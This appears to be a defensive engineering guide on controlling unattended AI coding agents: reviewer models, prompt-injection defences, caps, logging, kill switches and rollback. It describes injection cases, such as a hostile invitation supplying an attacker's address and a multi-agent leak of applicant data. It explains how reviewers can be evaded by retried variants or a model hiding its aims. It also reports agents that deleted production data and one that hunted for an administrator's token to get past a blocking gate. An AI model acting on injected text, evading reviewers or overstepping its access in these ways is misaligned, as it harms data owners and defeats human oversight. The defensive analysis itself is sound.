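The CaMeL system (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds a record of where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the mechanism. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and can only supply values to the plan. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

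The labels matter because a fixed plan can still send data to the wrong place. For example, if a user asks an agent to send confidential notes to the address in a meeting invitation, a hostile invitation can supply the attacker's address, even though it cannot add a step to the plan. CaMeL's policy would block the message because that address is not among the notes' permitted readers.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools, and completed a comparable share of tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction in completed tasks as comparatively modest. That result probably depends on tasks whose steps a model can predict. A defence with a fixed plan completed none of the open-ended tasks in *AgentDyn*. A fixed plan works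 well for refunding a list of customers but not for tracking down an unfamiliar bug.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that labels on data also fail to stop some leaks. If a plan chooses between two branches based on an answer from the quarantined model, hostile text can make that answer depend on private data. An outsider who can see which branch ran then learns something about the data, even though the agent never sent it. To prevent this, a system must label the choice of branch as well as the values.

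Peters-Gill and colleagues found a bigger problem when several CaMeL agents work together. An attack can succeed even when every agent is secure under CaMeL's own definition. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a hostile instruction, and the coordinator passed a summary to a notification agent. The database agent and the coordinator both treated the records as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the notification agent received the summary as part of its user's request, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

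The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted values between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo extended to several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The last two figures are so close that they provide little evidence of how much the extra protocol would help against someone who targets the gap between agents. The experiments also ran without data policies, so they measured hijacked plans but not leaks through planned calls. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to shrink with more capable models and was modest for the strongest.

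None of these designs checks whether the plan is what the user wanted. A privileged model that has read no hostile content can still respond to "clean up old branches" with a plan to delete the wrong ones. Catching that error requires a check that compares the action with the request.

### What Claude Code's reviewer sees and decides

Claude Code's auto mode has a reviewer model do this, but only for some actions. Anthropic lets the agent read and search files without review, and also edit files in the project, since people can inspect those edits later through version control. The reviewer judges shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, new subagents and file changes outside the project. Auto mode sets aside a user's standing permissions if they would allow almost any code to run. In the shop's case, the edit that makes every order free would go through unreviewed. The reviewer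 would judge the later upload, but its standard rules mainly cover destruction, leaks, weakened security and skipped safeguards, so it might not catch a bad price.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the agent's passwords to an outside address. The reviewer never sees the file, but it can see that the user did not ask to send passwords anywhere. Without tool results, however, the reviewer sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer cannot determine whether a search returned that name or the agent made it up.

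In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user authorised, when it also saw the agent's messages and the tool results. It had the fewest misses when it saw only tool calls, but then it blocked things the user had plainly requested.

The review has two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. The model checks the action against more than twenty blocking rules, then a short list of exceptions, then what the user authorised. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A separate scanner looks for hostile instructions in tool results and warns the agent about them.

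| Anthropic's test sample | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls by its employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Dangerous call missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous call missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

With the second stage, the reviewer blocks far fewer harmless calls but misses more harmful ones. An operator with a sensitive unattended job might prefer the stricter filter. But that filter refuses 8.5% of harmless calls, so those refusals alone would reach auto mode's limit of 20 after about 235 calls.

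Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, of which 20 are dangerous. The reviewer would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless calls (0.4%) and let through 3 or 4 of the 20 dangerous ones (17%). Only about 17 of its roughly 57 blocks would be correct. The number of misses is less certain because the 17% rate is based on only 52 cases. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or between 2 and 6 of the 20 dangerous calls.

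In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For instance, "Clean up the PR" does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. This suggests that the written task for an unattended run should state what the agent may not do, since the reviewer treats that task as the user's message.

Auto mode is also weak because it treats instructions in the user's message as consent. *Ajar* (2026) measured how much excess access various defences permit, and found that auto mode allowed every call tested when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. Anyone who can edit the stored task for an unattended run can therefore authorise a great deal. Anthropic describes a category of "hard denies", such as sending code or secrets outside, which the reviewer should refuse even if the user asks.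 Administrators can add to the category, but enforcing it still depends on a model recognising the action.

Anthropic has reported improvements to the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones got through. After Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% miss rate does not replace the 17% for overeager actions.

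### How OpenAI's reviewer differs

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, its reviewer judges only requests that need approval, mostly to do something outside the sandbox's limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way forward four times and stopped three times to ask the user, who would not be there to answer in an unattended run.

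| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Shell commands, web requests and other calls that earlier rules do not settle | Requests that would otherwise need a person's approval |
| What it sees | User messages and tool calls | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
| When repeated refusals interrupt the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

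Codex's reviewer can also look things up with read-only checks. This gives it more evidence than Claude Code's reviewer has about where a detail came from, but it also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI and Anthropic have made opposite choices, and neither has published a comparison of the two reviewers on the same actions.

OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% if it includes destructive deletions and tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues say that most of those misses were not serious. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of a small set of real cases, but this lower figure doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because artificial cases may be easier to recognise.

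OpenAI advises teams that see too many harmless requests to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, they could permit one test command or one extra folder. I expect this to matter even more overnight, when each wrong refusal may delay the work by hours.

An unattended job may not get either reviewer. Auto-review works only where approvals are interactive, so if an operator sets approvals to "never", no requests reach it. In Claude Code, interactive sessions start in auto mode, but unattended "headless" runs start in manual mode, according to the November 2026 edition of *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Whoever sets up the job has to choose the reviewer and confirm that it is running.

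### Resistance to repeated attacks

The agent's own model may also resist hostile instructions, which leaves less for the reviewer to catch. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single attack attempt on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time. When attackers made 100 attempts and adapted to earlier results, the chance of at least one success was 5% to 6%. That chance would be nearly 10% if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, so persistence seems to help somewhat less than that calculation predicts, but it still raises the attacker's chances about fiftyfold. Anyone can file bug reports with the shop, and if each report starts a new run, an attacker can make a hundred attempts in an evening.

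In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test newer models with 72 attack scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With permission checks switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access.

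These results are encouraging for Claude, but they do not rule out a true attack success rate of up to about 4%. The ten repeats of a scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the sample is closer to 72 independent tests than 720, and a rate that high could still produce no successes in 72. The attacks had been optimised against Opus 4.7 and did not adapt to the models in the test, so the result does not change the figure for 100 attempts. The comparison with OpenAI is also limited because Anthropic paid for it, the test used neither company's own browser safeguards, and OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

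### When a reviewer model is good enough

A reviewer model's main advantage over a person is that it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked dangerous commands at the same rate throughout a session, while the testers' rate fell as the session went on. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. It also examines every action sent to it, at any hour.

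Evidence from real use is weaker but consistent with this. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The reviewer may not explain the whole gap, because people may choose auto mode for different kinds of work and another model graded the harm.

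A reviewer model can share the agent's blind spots. If both misunderstand what a command does, or both take a vague remark as permission, the review adds nothing. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer makes it harder for the agent to persuade it, but does not correct a misunderstanding they share. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also warn against relying on it to stop a model that deliberately hides its aims, which could make a harmful request look benign or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

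For the shop's coding agent, a reviewer model can reasonably replace approval prompts for ordinary shell commands, since the agent has no production credentials and a colleague reads the result. It would be a poor sole control on refunds, where a fixed limit has little downside and works the same way on an attacker's hundredth attempt as on the first. An unattended agent also should not make high-stakes changes to live systems with only a reviewer model's approval, since even Anthropic recommends human review there.

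### What a block means when nobody can be asked

When a control blocks an action in an unattended run, the harness can refuse the action and let the agent continue, stop the run, or queue the action for a person. Both companies' reviewers start by refusing and letting the agent continue, so that a mistaken refusal doesn't ruin an overnight run. Claude Code returns the reason and tells the agent to find a safer path without working around the block. Codex gives a similar instruction, and its agent finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases.

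Letting an agent continue after a refusal also gives it more chances to get the action past the reviewer. If a reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions and the agent tries three variants of one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, and somewhat less if the variants are similar. This is a good reason to stop the agent after the first refusal if the action is serious, such as an attempt to read another system's credentials.

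Stopping can also be dangerous if the agent is halfway through a change. A half-finished change to a database's structure may do harm, unlike a half-finished code fix on a branch. The harness in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) rolls back a blocked command before telling the agent why it was blocked. Rollback works for files and other things the harness controls, but not for an email that has already been sent.

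Queuing suits actions that may be legitimate but exceed the agent's authority. OpenAI advises pausing a task that outgrows its original scope and requesting a decision, rather than quietly widening access. The refund software could queue any claim for a missing item while the agent continues with other customers. The person who decides in the morning needs to see the amount, the order and the evidence, not just the tool's name. Codex handles such approvals sensibly by letting a user approve one exact action that the reviewer refused. The approval covers one retry, which still goes through the reviewer.

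The harness also needs a rule for when the reviewer does not answer, because its service may be down or too slow. Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and sends the agent a message that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. In an unattended run, the harness should still hold the action until it gets an approval.

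## Delay, limit, watch and reverse what the agent does

The shop can let an agent work through the night and hold most of its output for a human decision later, as it would a refund claim that waits until morning. Any change the agent proposes outside its own environment stays a draft, a pull request or a queued payment until someone accepts it. For effects that cannot wait, the shop can limit their number, watch for trouble and prepare to undo the damage.

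### Hold the output until a person has seen it

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes such an arrangement for agents that operate systems on Kubernetes, software that manages large groups of containers. "Observe" tools read, "propose" tools open a pull request or produce a trial plan, and "act" tools change the system directly. Every act tool has a propose alternative. The agent may use propose tools at any hour because the live system does not change until a person merges the request. Separate software then applies the change and keeps a history that operators can use to undo it.

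Holding an agent's output for review does three of the four jobs of an approval prompt. It blocks the effect, lets a person compare the result with what they wanted, and records who accepted it. It doesn't do the fourth, which is to let the person step in during the run. If the agent has no permission to merge, send or pay, software outside the model enforces the hold before the effect occurs. Holding the output can therefore replace per-action approval for outward effects.

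Holding an agent's work for review does not protect sensitive records the agent has already read. Letting an agent draft replies to customers has the same weakness. The work also has to be held somewhere private, where nothing runs before review. A pull request in a public repository publishes its contents as soon as it is opened. If the shop's pipeline automatically tests each new branch using its own credentials, code in the branch runs before anyone has reviewed it.

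The action that runs must also be the one the person approved. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name and its exact arguments, and makes the approval expire. If a queued refund changes from £6.40 to £64.00, the hash changes too and the approval no longer applies. For a pull request, the shop can similarly cancel an approval whenever the agent adds to the branch.

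### When proposals arrive faster than people can read them

According to AWS's *Balancing speed and safety*, a single agent can open dozens of pull requests in an afternoon. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how a large increase in pull requests affected review at one software company, where the chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

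| | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so roughly nine times as many had no human review. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

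The consequences for quality are less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They caution that these measures miss defects and incidents. The company was also unusually keen on AI. Most of the code came from developers working with AI tools, and unattended agents could fill a review queue even faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar evidence from elsewhere, including a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review.

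AWS recommends matching the depth of review to the risk, with a light check for routine changes and a second reviewer for security-sensitive ones. It also suggests two decision points, one after the automated security scans and one before the change goes live. Varying the review by risk is sensible as long as the agent doesn't decide which changes are routine. The shop could decide that with a fixed rule, such as a full review of any change that touches prices, payments or tests.

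A limit on unreviewed work is simpler. If an agent proposes 30 changes a night and the team can properly review 12 a day, the backlog reaches 90 after five days. The team will then probably approve changes faster or stop reviewing them. If the harness blocks new runs while 15 proposals are waiting, the agent sits idle, but someone still reviews each change.

### Cap how much a run can do

Some work loses its value if delayed, such as restarting a failed service at three in the morning. For such work, the organization can limit the number of tool calls, changes per hour, spending and the length of the run. The spending limit should cover both model charges and what the agent buys or pays out.

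A cap lets the shop calculate the most it can lose. With a maximum of £20 per refund and 30 refunds a night, the agent can give away at most £600 a night. The cap has to apply across runs, though. If each support ticket starts a new run with its own allowance, someone who files 50 tickets raises the maximum to £30,000. Caps also do little to prevent a single catastrophic action. The deletion at PocketOS took one call and nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, so no hourly limit above zero would have prevented it.

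A circuit breaker stops a run when its behaviour suggests something is wrong, even if the run is still within its allowance. In Podala Narasimha's design, the breaker trips after repeated refusals, repeated failed attempts to repair the same thing, or a change that does not improve the problem that prompted it, and then hands the incident to a person. Suppose an agent keeps restarting a service that is failing because of a database fault. Each restart is permitted but makes the outage worse. The breaker ends the loop after a fixed number of attempts. A person should have to reset the breaker, because if it reset itself the loop would continue, only more slowly.

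The same paper varies the agent's freedom by the type of action and the system it affects. "Staging" here means a rehearsal copy of the live system:

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person merges it |
| Change something directly | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to someone | Needs approval |
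| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

In an unattended run, an action that needs approval must either wait or be refused. The first row is the least convincing, because a read can expose data that nobody can make secret again. Other parts of the design reduce this risk by keeping passwords away from the agent and removing personal data from logs before the agent reads them.

Podala Narasimha does not test the tiers, the budgets or the breaker. The evaluation consists of a table matching threats to controls and four scenarios worked through on paper, with no measurements of attack success, delay or cost. Podala Narasimha calls runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker, but gives no incident counts and suggests no values for the budgets. A team could set the budgets slightly above what the busiest legitimate run uses during a supervised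 trial.

### Keep records the agent cannot change

Without an approval prompt, the logs have to establish who authorised the work and what came of it. OpenAI lists the minimum to collect, which for one of the shop's refunds might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Who started the work, which agent and which task | Support manager's nightly job, refund agent, run 212 |
| Relevant context and policy | A reference to ticket 8841, refund rule version 3 |
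| Action and destination | Refund of 640 pence on order 51873, payment service |
| Approvals and enforcement decisions | Rule passed, no approval needed |
| Result and material effect | Payment of £6.40 confirmed |
| Link to other security logs | The payment service's transaction number |

The log should also include refused attempts so that responders can tell failed attacks from successful ones. It contains only a reference to the ticket because OpenAI advises against copying private content into logs without a reason.

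The agent must have no way to edit or delete these records. Otherwise an attacker who controls the agent can remove the evidence, or the agent itself might delete old logs to free disk space. The harness, the network proxy and the payment service should each send their records to a separate store that the agent's credentials cannot reach. The records will still contain some text the agent wrote, because its tool calls include it. In one of Podala Narasimha's scenarios, an attacker writes a log line telling any agent that reads it to shut down the checkout service. A company that uses a second agent to read its logs should therefore treat the logs as untrusted text.

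A leak through a permitted connection looks like any other authorised call in the log, so changes in the pattern of calls are often easier to notice. Podala Narasimha regards a sudden rise in refused calls as a strong signal that an attack is in progress, and also looks for unfamiliar kinds of action and unusual rates.

Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. When Anthropic put Claude Cowork in a virtual machine, this software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing. Anthropic explains that the whole virtual machine looks like a single program from the outside. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this "is not the same as live monitoring".

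The virtual machine is usually still worth having, since it prevents some harm that the detection software could only report. A company can regain some visibility by watching the points where the agent's actions leave the machine, such as the proxy and the services the agent uses. It can also run a monitor inside the machine. Podala Narasimha's design uses Tetragon, a kernel-level monitor, to kill any sandboxed program that tries to open a credentials file. If the sandbox is a virtual machine with its own kernel, such a monitor would probably have to run in that kernel to see the attempt, and an agent that gained full control of the machine could disable it.

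### How much happens before anyone reacts

The harm done before a response is roughly the agent's rate of change multiplied by the time it takes to notice and act. An agent that alters two customer records a second, with 15 minutes between the first bad change and the moment someone stops it, makes

2 × 60 × 15 = 1,800 changes.

Fifteen minutes would be a good response time during office hours. If the alert arrives at two in the morning and nobody reads it until eight, the total is 43,200 records. To limit the damage to 50 records, someone would have to stop the agent within 25 seconds, so in practice software has to do it.

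Two changes a second may be a low estimate. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code did this, which would be about 466 deletions a second. If the allegation is accurate, the damage was done before anyone could have opened an alert, as at PocketOS. OpenAI's guide and Podala Narasimha's paper recommend monitoring but give no detection times, so a team has to measure its own.

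For this reason, monitoring alone seldom replaces a preventive control, and it works better with a cap. If the agent is limited to 100 changed records in any hour, it can change at most 100 during the same 15-minute delay, instead of 1,800. Monitoring may be enough by itself when each change is small and easy to reverse, and little depends on the data before someone corrects it.

### Stop the run and revoke its access

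Once someone notices a problem, they have to both stop the agent's process and revoke its credentials, because each step leaves different work going on:

| What the responder does | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the process | New decisions by this agent | Tokens already issued, subagents on other machines, jobs that other services have accepted |
| Revokes the credentials | New requests that need them | The process itself, changes to local files, requests already under way, sessions that a service does not check again |

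Suppose the shop's finance agent has sent the payment service a batch of 30 refunds. Stopping the agent does not recall the batch, and revoking its token may not either, because the service has already accepted the request. The responder has to cancel the batch at the payment service and then find out which refunds went through.

Podala Narasimha combines the steps into a kill switch, a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its processes, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway that handles its tool calls. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity is enough even if a process survives, because everything the agent does passes through the gateway. That holds for new calls if the gateway is the only route. OpenAI is more cautious and tells responders to verify that tokens already issued and work already delegated are contained.

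At night, software may have to respond first. OpenAI would limit automatic responses to containment steps with narrow effects that people have approved in advance, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. Suspending the shop's agent meets these conditions because a false alarm would do little more than delay a run, but restoring a database does not, because a mistake could destroy a day's orders.

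### Undo what can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort actions by what it would take to reverse them. The classes and suggested rules are theirs, and the examples apply them to the shop:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act | Search the code |
| R1 | Restoring a saved state exactly | Act, then notify someone | Edit a file in the project |
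| R2 | A known further step at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Rent a test server, then cancel it |
| R3 | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Refund the wrong customer |
| R4 | No recovery is possible | Never act without authorisation | Email customers' addresses to an outsider |

An action belongs in R1 only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its operator can already restore that state without help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. An audit log might meet only the first of these conditions.

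The classes do not measure severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. Small refunds might belong in R3, but the shop may reasonably let its agent pay them under a fixed rule because it can afford to lose £600. Following the suggested rules exactly would also cause many interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy to recorded benchmark runs, without any agreed budget for R2. Of the 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request for approval.

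Teams should classify their own tools instead of adopting the published labels. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 tools. When one of the two researchers reviewed 150 of the tools with the help of AI suggestions, only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more cautious.

Versioning, which keeps earlier copies of each file or record, is the usual way to meet the first condition for R1. But restoring an old copy can destroy newer work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a colleague then made a legitimate change, and the software restored the original, erasing the colleague's work in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. The shop would similarly lose a morning's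 new orders if it restored last night's database. The tests used small files made for the purpose, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

Delaying deletions gives people time to object. At the time of the PocketOS incident, the hosting company Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person clicked a button, but not when a program requested them, according to the company's own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Even 48 hours can be too short, since a deletion at ten on Friday night becomes final at ten on Sunday night, before anyone is back at work. The delay should be longer than the team's longest absence, and the agent must not be able to shorten it or permanently delete the data before it ends.

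Backups need the same protection. PocketOS's founder says that Railway kept volume backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted the backups too. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site. Railway recovered the data, but only after the founder had waited more than 30 hours without hearing whether recovery was possible. The shop should keep at least one copy in a separate account, under credentials that are never on a machine the agent can reach.

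Restoring the agent itself can cause new damage. Some harnesses save checkpoints so that an agent can resume after a crash. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an attack in which a dishonest payee crashes the agent just after it makes a bank transfer. The restored agent has no record of the payment, so it tries again with a new reference number, and the bank treats this as a second transfer. The paper surveyed 12 agent frameworks, and none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces such failures to checkpoints that don't record which effects have already been released. The shop's refund rule subtracts earlier refunds, so it should catch a repeat as long as the payment service updates its records before the agent retries.

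When an organisation cannot restore the old state, it may be able to compensate for the change, for example by cancelling an order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends that the policy permitting an action also name the compensating action, and that actions with no remedy require explicit authorisation. Compensation can also fail, such as when a customer has already spent a mistaken refund.

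Research offers little help with these cases. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included any way to roll something back, and even fewer covered reversing outside effects such as payments.

Many payments can't be reversed once the money has moved, and disclosure can never be undone. People who have read a message still know what it said after it is deleted. Changing a leaked password protects the account from further access with that password but doesn't recover what an intruder has already taken, and nobody can change a customer's past orders or medical history. For these effects, the shop should hold the output for a person to review or keep the data away from the agent.

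## Match controls to risks and calculate what remains

Each control addresses only some risks. A backup can restore a deleted database, for example, but can't undo the leak of a customer list. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, describes one that tried to clear a lock with an administrative purge command. A server-side gate blocked the command seven times. The agent tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup settings file, and none worked. A similar gate might have saved the database at PocketOS, where the agent also used a token it had found, but it would not have stopped either agent from sending the token to a stranger.

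A team therefore has to choose controls for one risk at a time, and then work out how much harm still gets past them.

### Controls for seven risks

The table assumes the team has already removed any access the task does not need, which is the first step for every risk. Where a cell names a source, that source recommends the control, describes it working or shows it failing. Cells marked "Reasoning" have no such source. No source compares all the controls in a row, so the order within each row is a judgement.

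| Risk | Strongest substitute | A second that fails differently | Looks relevant but does little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data disclosure | Egress control that checks the account as well as the address. Source: Anthropic | A reviewer model that judges what the agent sends. Source: Anthropic | Removing secrets from logs. Source: Goel |
| Destructive change | A check at the affected system that refuses the action whatever credential the agent uses. Source: *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* | Backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach. Reasoning | A reviewer that sees only the command. Source: *Shall We Approve?* |
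| Unauthorised transaction | A limit that the payment service enforces. Source: OpenAI | A person's decision on any new commitment. Source: OpenAI | Egress control. Reasoning |
| Credential theft | A broker that keeps the credential outside the sandbox. Source: Microsoft | Egress control, in case the agent finds another credential. Source: NVIDIA | Keeping secrets in environment variables. Source: Goel |
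| Harmful code reaching production | A protected branch that needs a person's approval. Source: AWS | Security scans that can stop a release. Source: AWS | A sandbox around the agent. Source: Goel |
| Persistence through memory or configuration | A new environment for each run, with settings the agent cannot change. Source: NVIDIA | Version control for instruction files, so that changes are visible. Source: AWS | Restarting a container that keeps its storage. Source: Eykholt and colleagues |
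| Runaway cost | A cap on calls and spending, enforced outside the agent. Source: OpenAI | A circuit breaker that stops repeated failures. Source: Podala Narasimha | A billing alert that nobody reads until morning. Reasoning |

The controls in the last column are easy to overrate because they are useful for other purposes. A sandbox protects the machine the agent runs on, but the agent's code is meant to be used elsewhere. Goel points out that a sandboxed agent can trigger a pipeline that runs with production credentials, so its code may end up with far more access than the agent had.

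A reviewer that sees only the command can miss a deletion because the command may be exactly what the user asked for. *Shall We Approve?* describes two such cases that Claude Code's auto mode allowed. In one, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a program called `tool`, which also overwrote a source file with a comment. In the other, a requested database migration also dropped three tables. The paper's own approver first runs each command in a sandbox and reads a short report of what changed. For the migration, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, which was enough for the approver to block the command. Approval typically took about three seconds, so this review seems practical for an overnight run.

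Restarting the agent does not remove a hostile note it has saved. In one of the products Eykholt and colleagues tested, files carried over from one container to the next. Version control covers instruction files but often not an agent's memory. For memory, *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) recommends access controls and a record of who wrote each entry. With that record, the shop could delete everything the agent had saved after reading a particular bug report.

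Eykholt and colleagues also found that developers had relied on the monitoring already in place for ordinary applications. This monitoring did not stop the testers from taking control, even though it seems relevant to an agent that runs code.

Egress control is the strongest control in one row, the second strongest in another and nearly useless in a third. A single ranking of controls would not show these differences.

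### What gets past two controls

For data disclosure, the table pairs an egress filter with a reviewer model on the assumption that they fail differently. A numerical example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose an agent works on a confidential code repository every night, with these inputs:

- The agent meets 10 hostile instructions a month (invented).
- It follows 5% of them (invented).
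- The egress filter misses 5% of attempts to send data out (invented).
- The reviewer misses 17% of those attempts (invented for this purpose, though it borrows Anthropic's measured miss rate for overeager actions).

The agent is hijacked 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 times a month, or once every two months. We assume the agent tries once per hijack to send the code to the attacker.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual rule for layers of defence. If the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. The expected number of disclosures is then

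0.5 × 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.00425 a month,

or about one in 20 years.

But the uploads the filter misses all go to approved domains where the attacker also has an account, such as the code-hosting site. The reviewer could miss the same uploads if it trusts those domains too, and a team could easily cause this by accident. Anthropic's reviewer has a setting that lists the domains and services a company considers its own, and by default it trusts only the current repository. If the team copies the filter's approved list into that setting, one bad entry can defeat both controls. Claude Cowork's filter has already failed on an approved domain in a real attack.

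If the reviewer misses everything sent through an approved domain, it misses all of the 5% that the filter lets through:

0.5 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.025 disclosures a month.

This is about six times higher, or one disclosure every 40 months. The calculation should have used the reviewer's miss rate on attempts that get past the filter, instead of its average miss rate of 17%. The two rates are equal only if the filter and the reviewer fail independently.

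### How often controls fail together

Yang (2026) measured this kind of correlated failure in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Yang compared a layer of 174 text-matching rules with four reviewer models.

| Pair | Expected to miss together if independent | Actually missed together |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewer models, each missing 10.5% alone | 1.1% | 5.2% |
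| Rules missing 13.4% and a reviewer missing 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

To express how much a second layer adds, Yang converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers:

*n* = ln(*P*) / ln(*g*)

*P* is the share of attacks that every layer missed, and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Two fully independent layers give *n* = 2. For the two reviewers, *n* is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3, so the second reviewer added roughly a third of a layer. For the rules and the reviewer, *n* is about 2.1.

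Using a reviewer from another company helped very little. Pairs that included a model from a third vendor scored 1.26 to 1.43, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs from the same vendor. AWS recommends that a different model review an agent's code, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. This is still a reasonable way to separate author from reviewer, but Yang's results suggest that a second reviewer model adds much less than its accuracy alone implies.

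Some actions are hard for any model to judge. Yang estimates that this shared difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the extra joint failures, depending on the method, but could not establish what explains the rest. For a security team, the size of the overlap matters more than its cause, because the same number of attacks get through whatever the cause.

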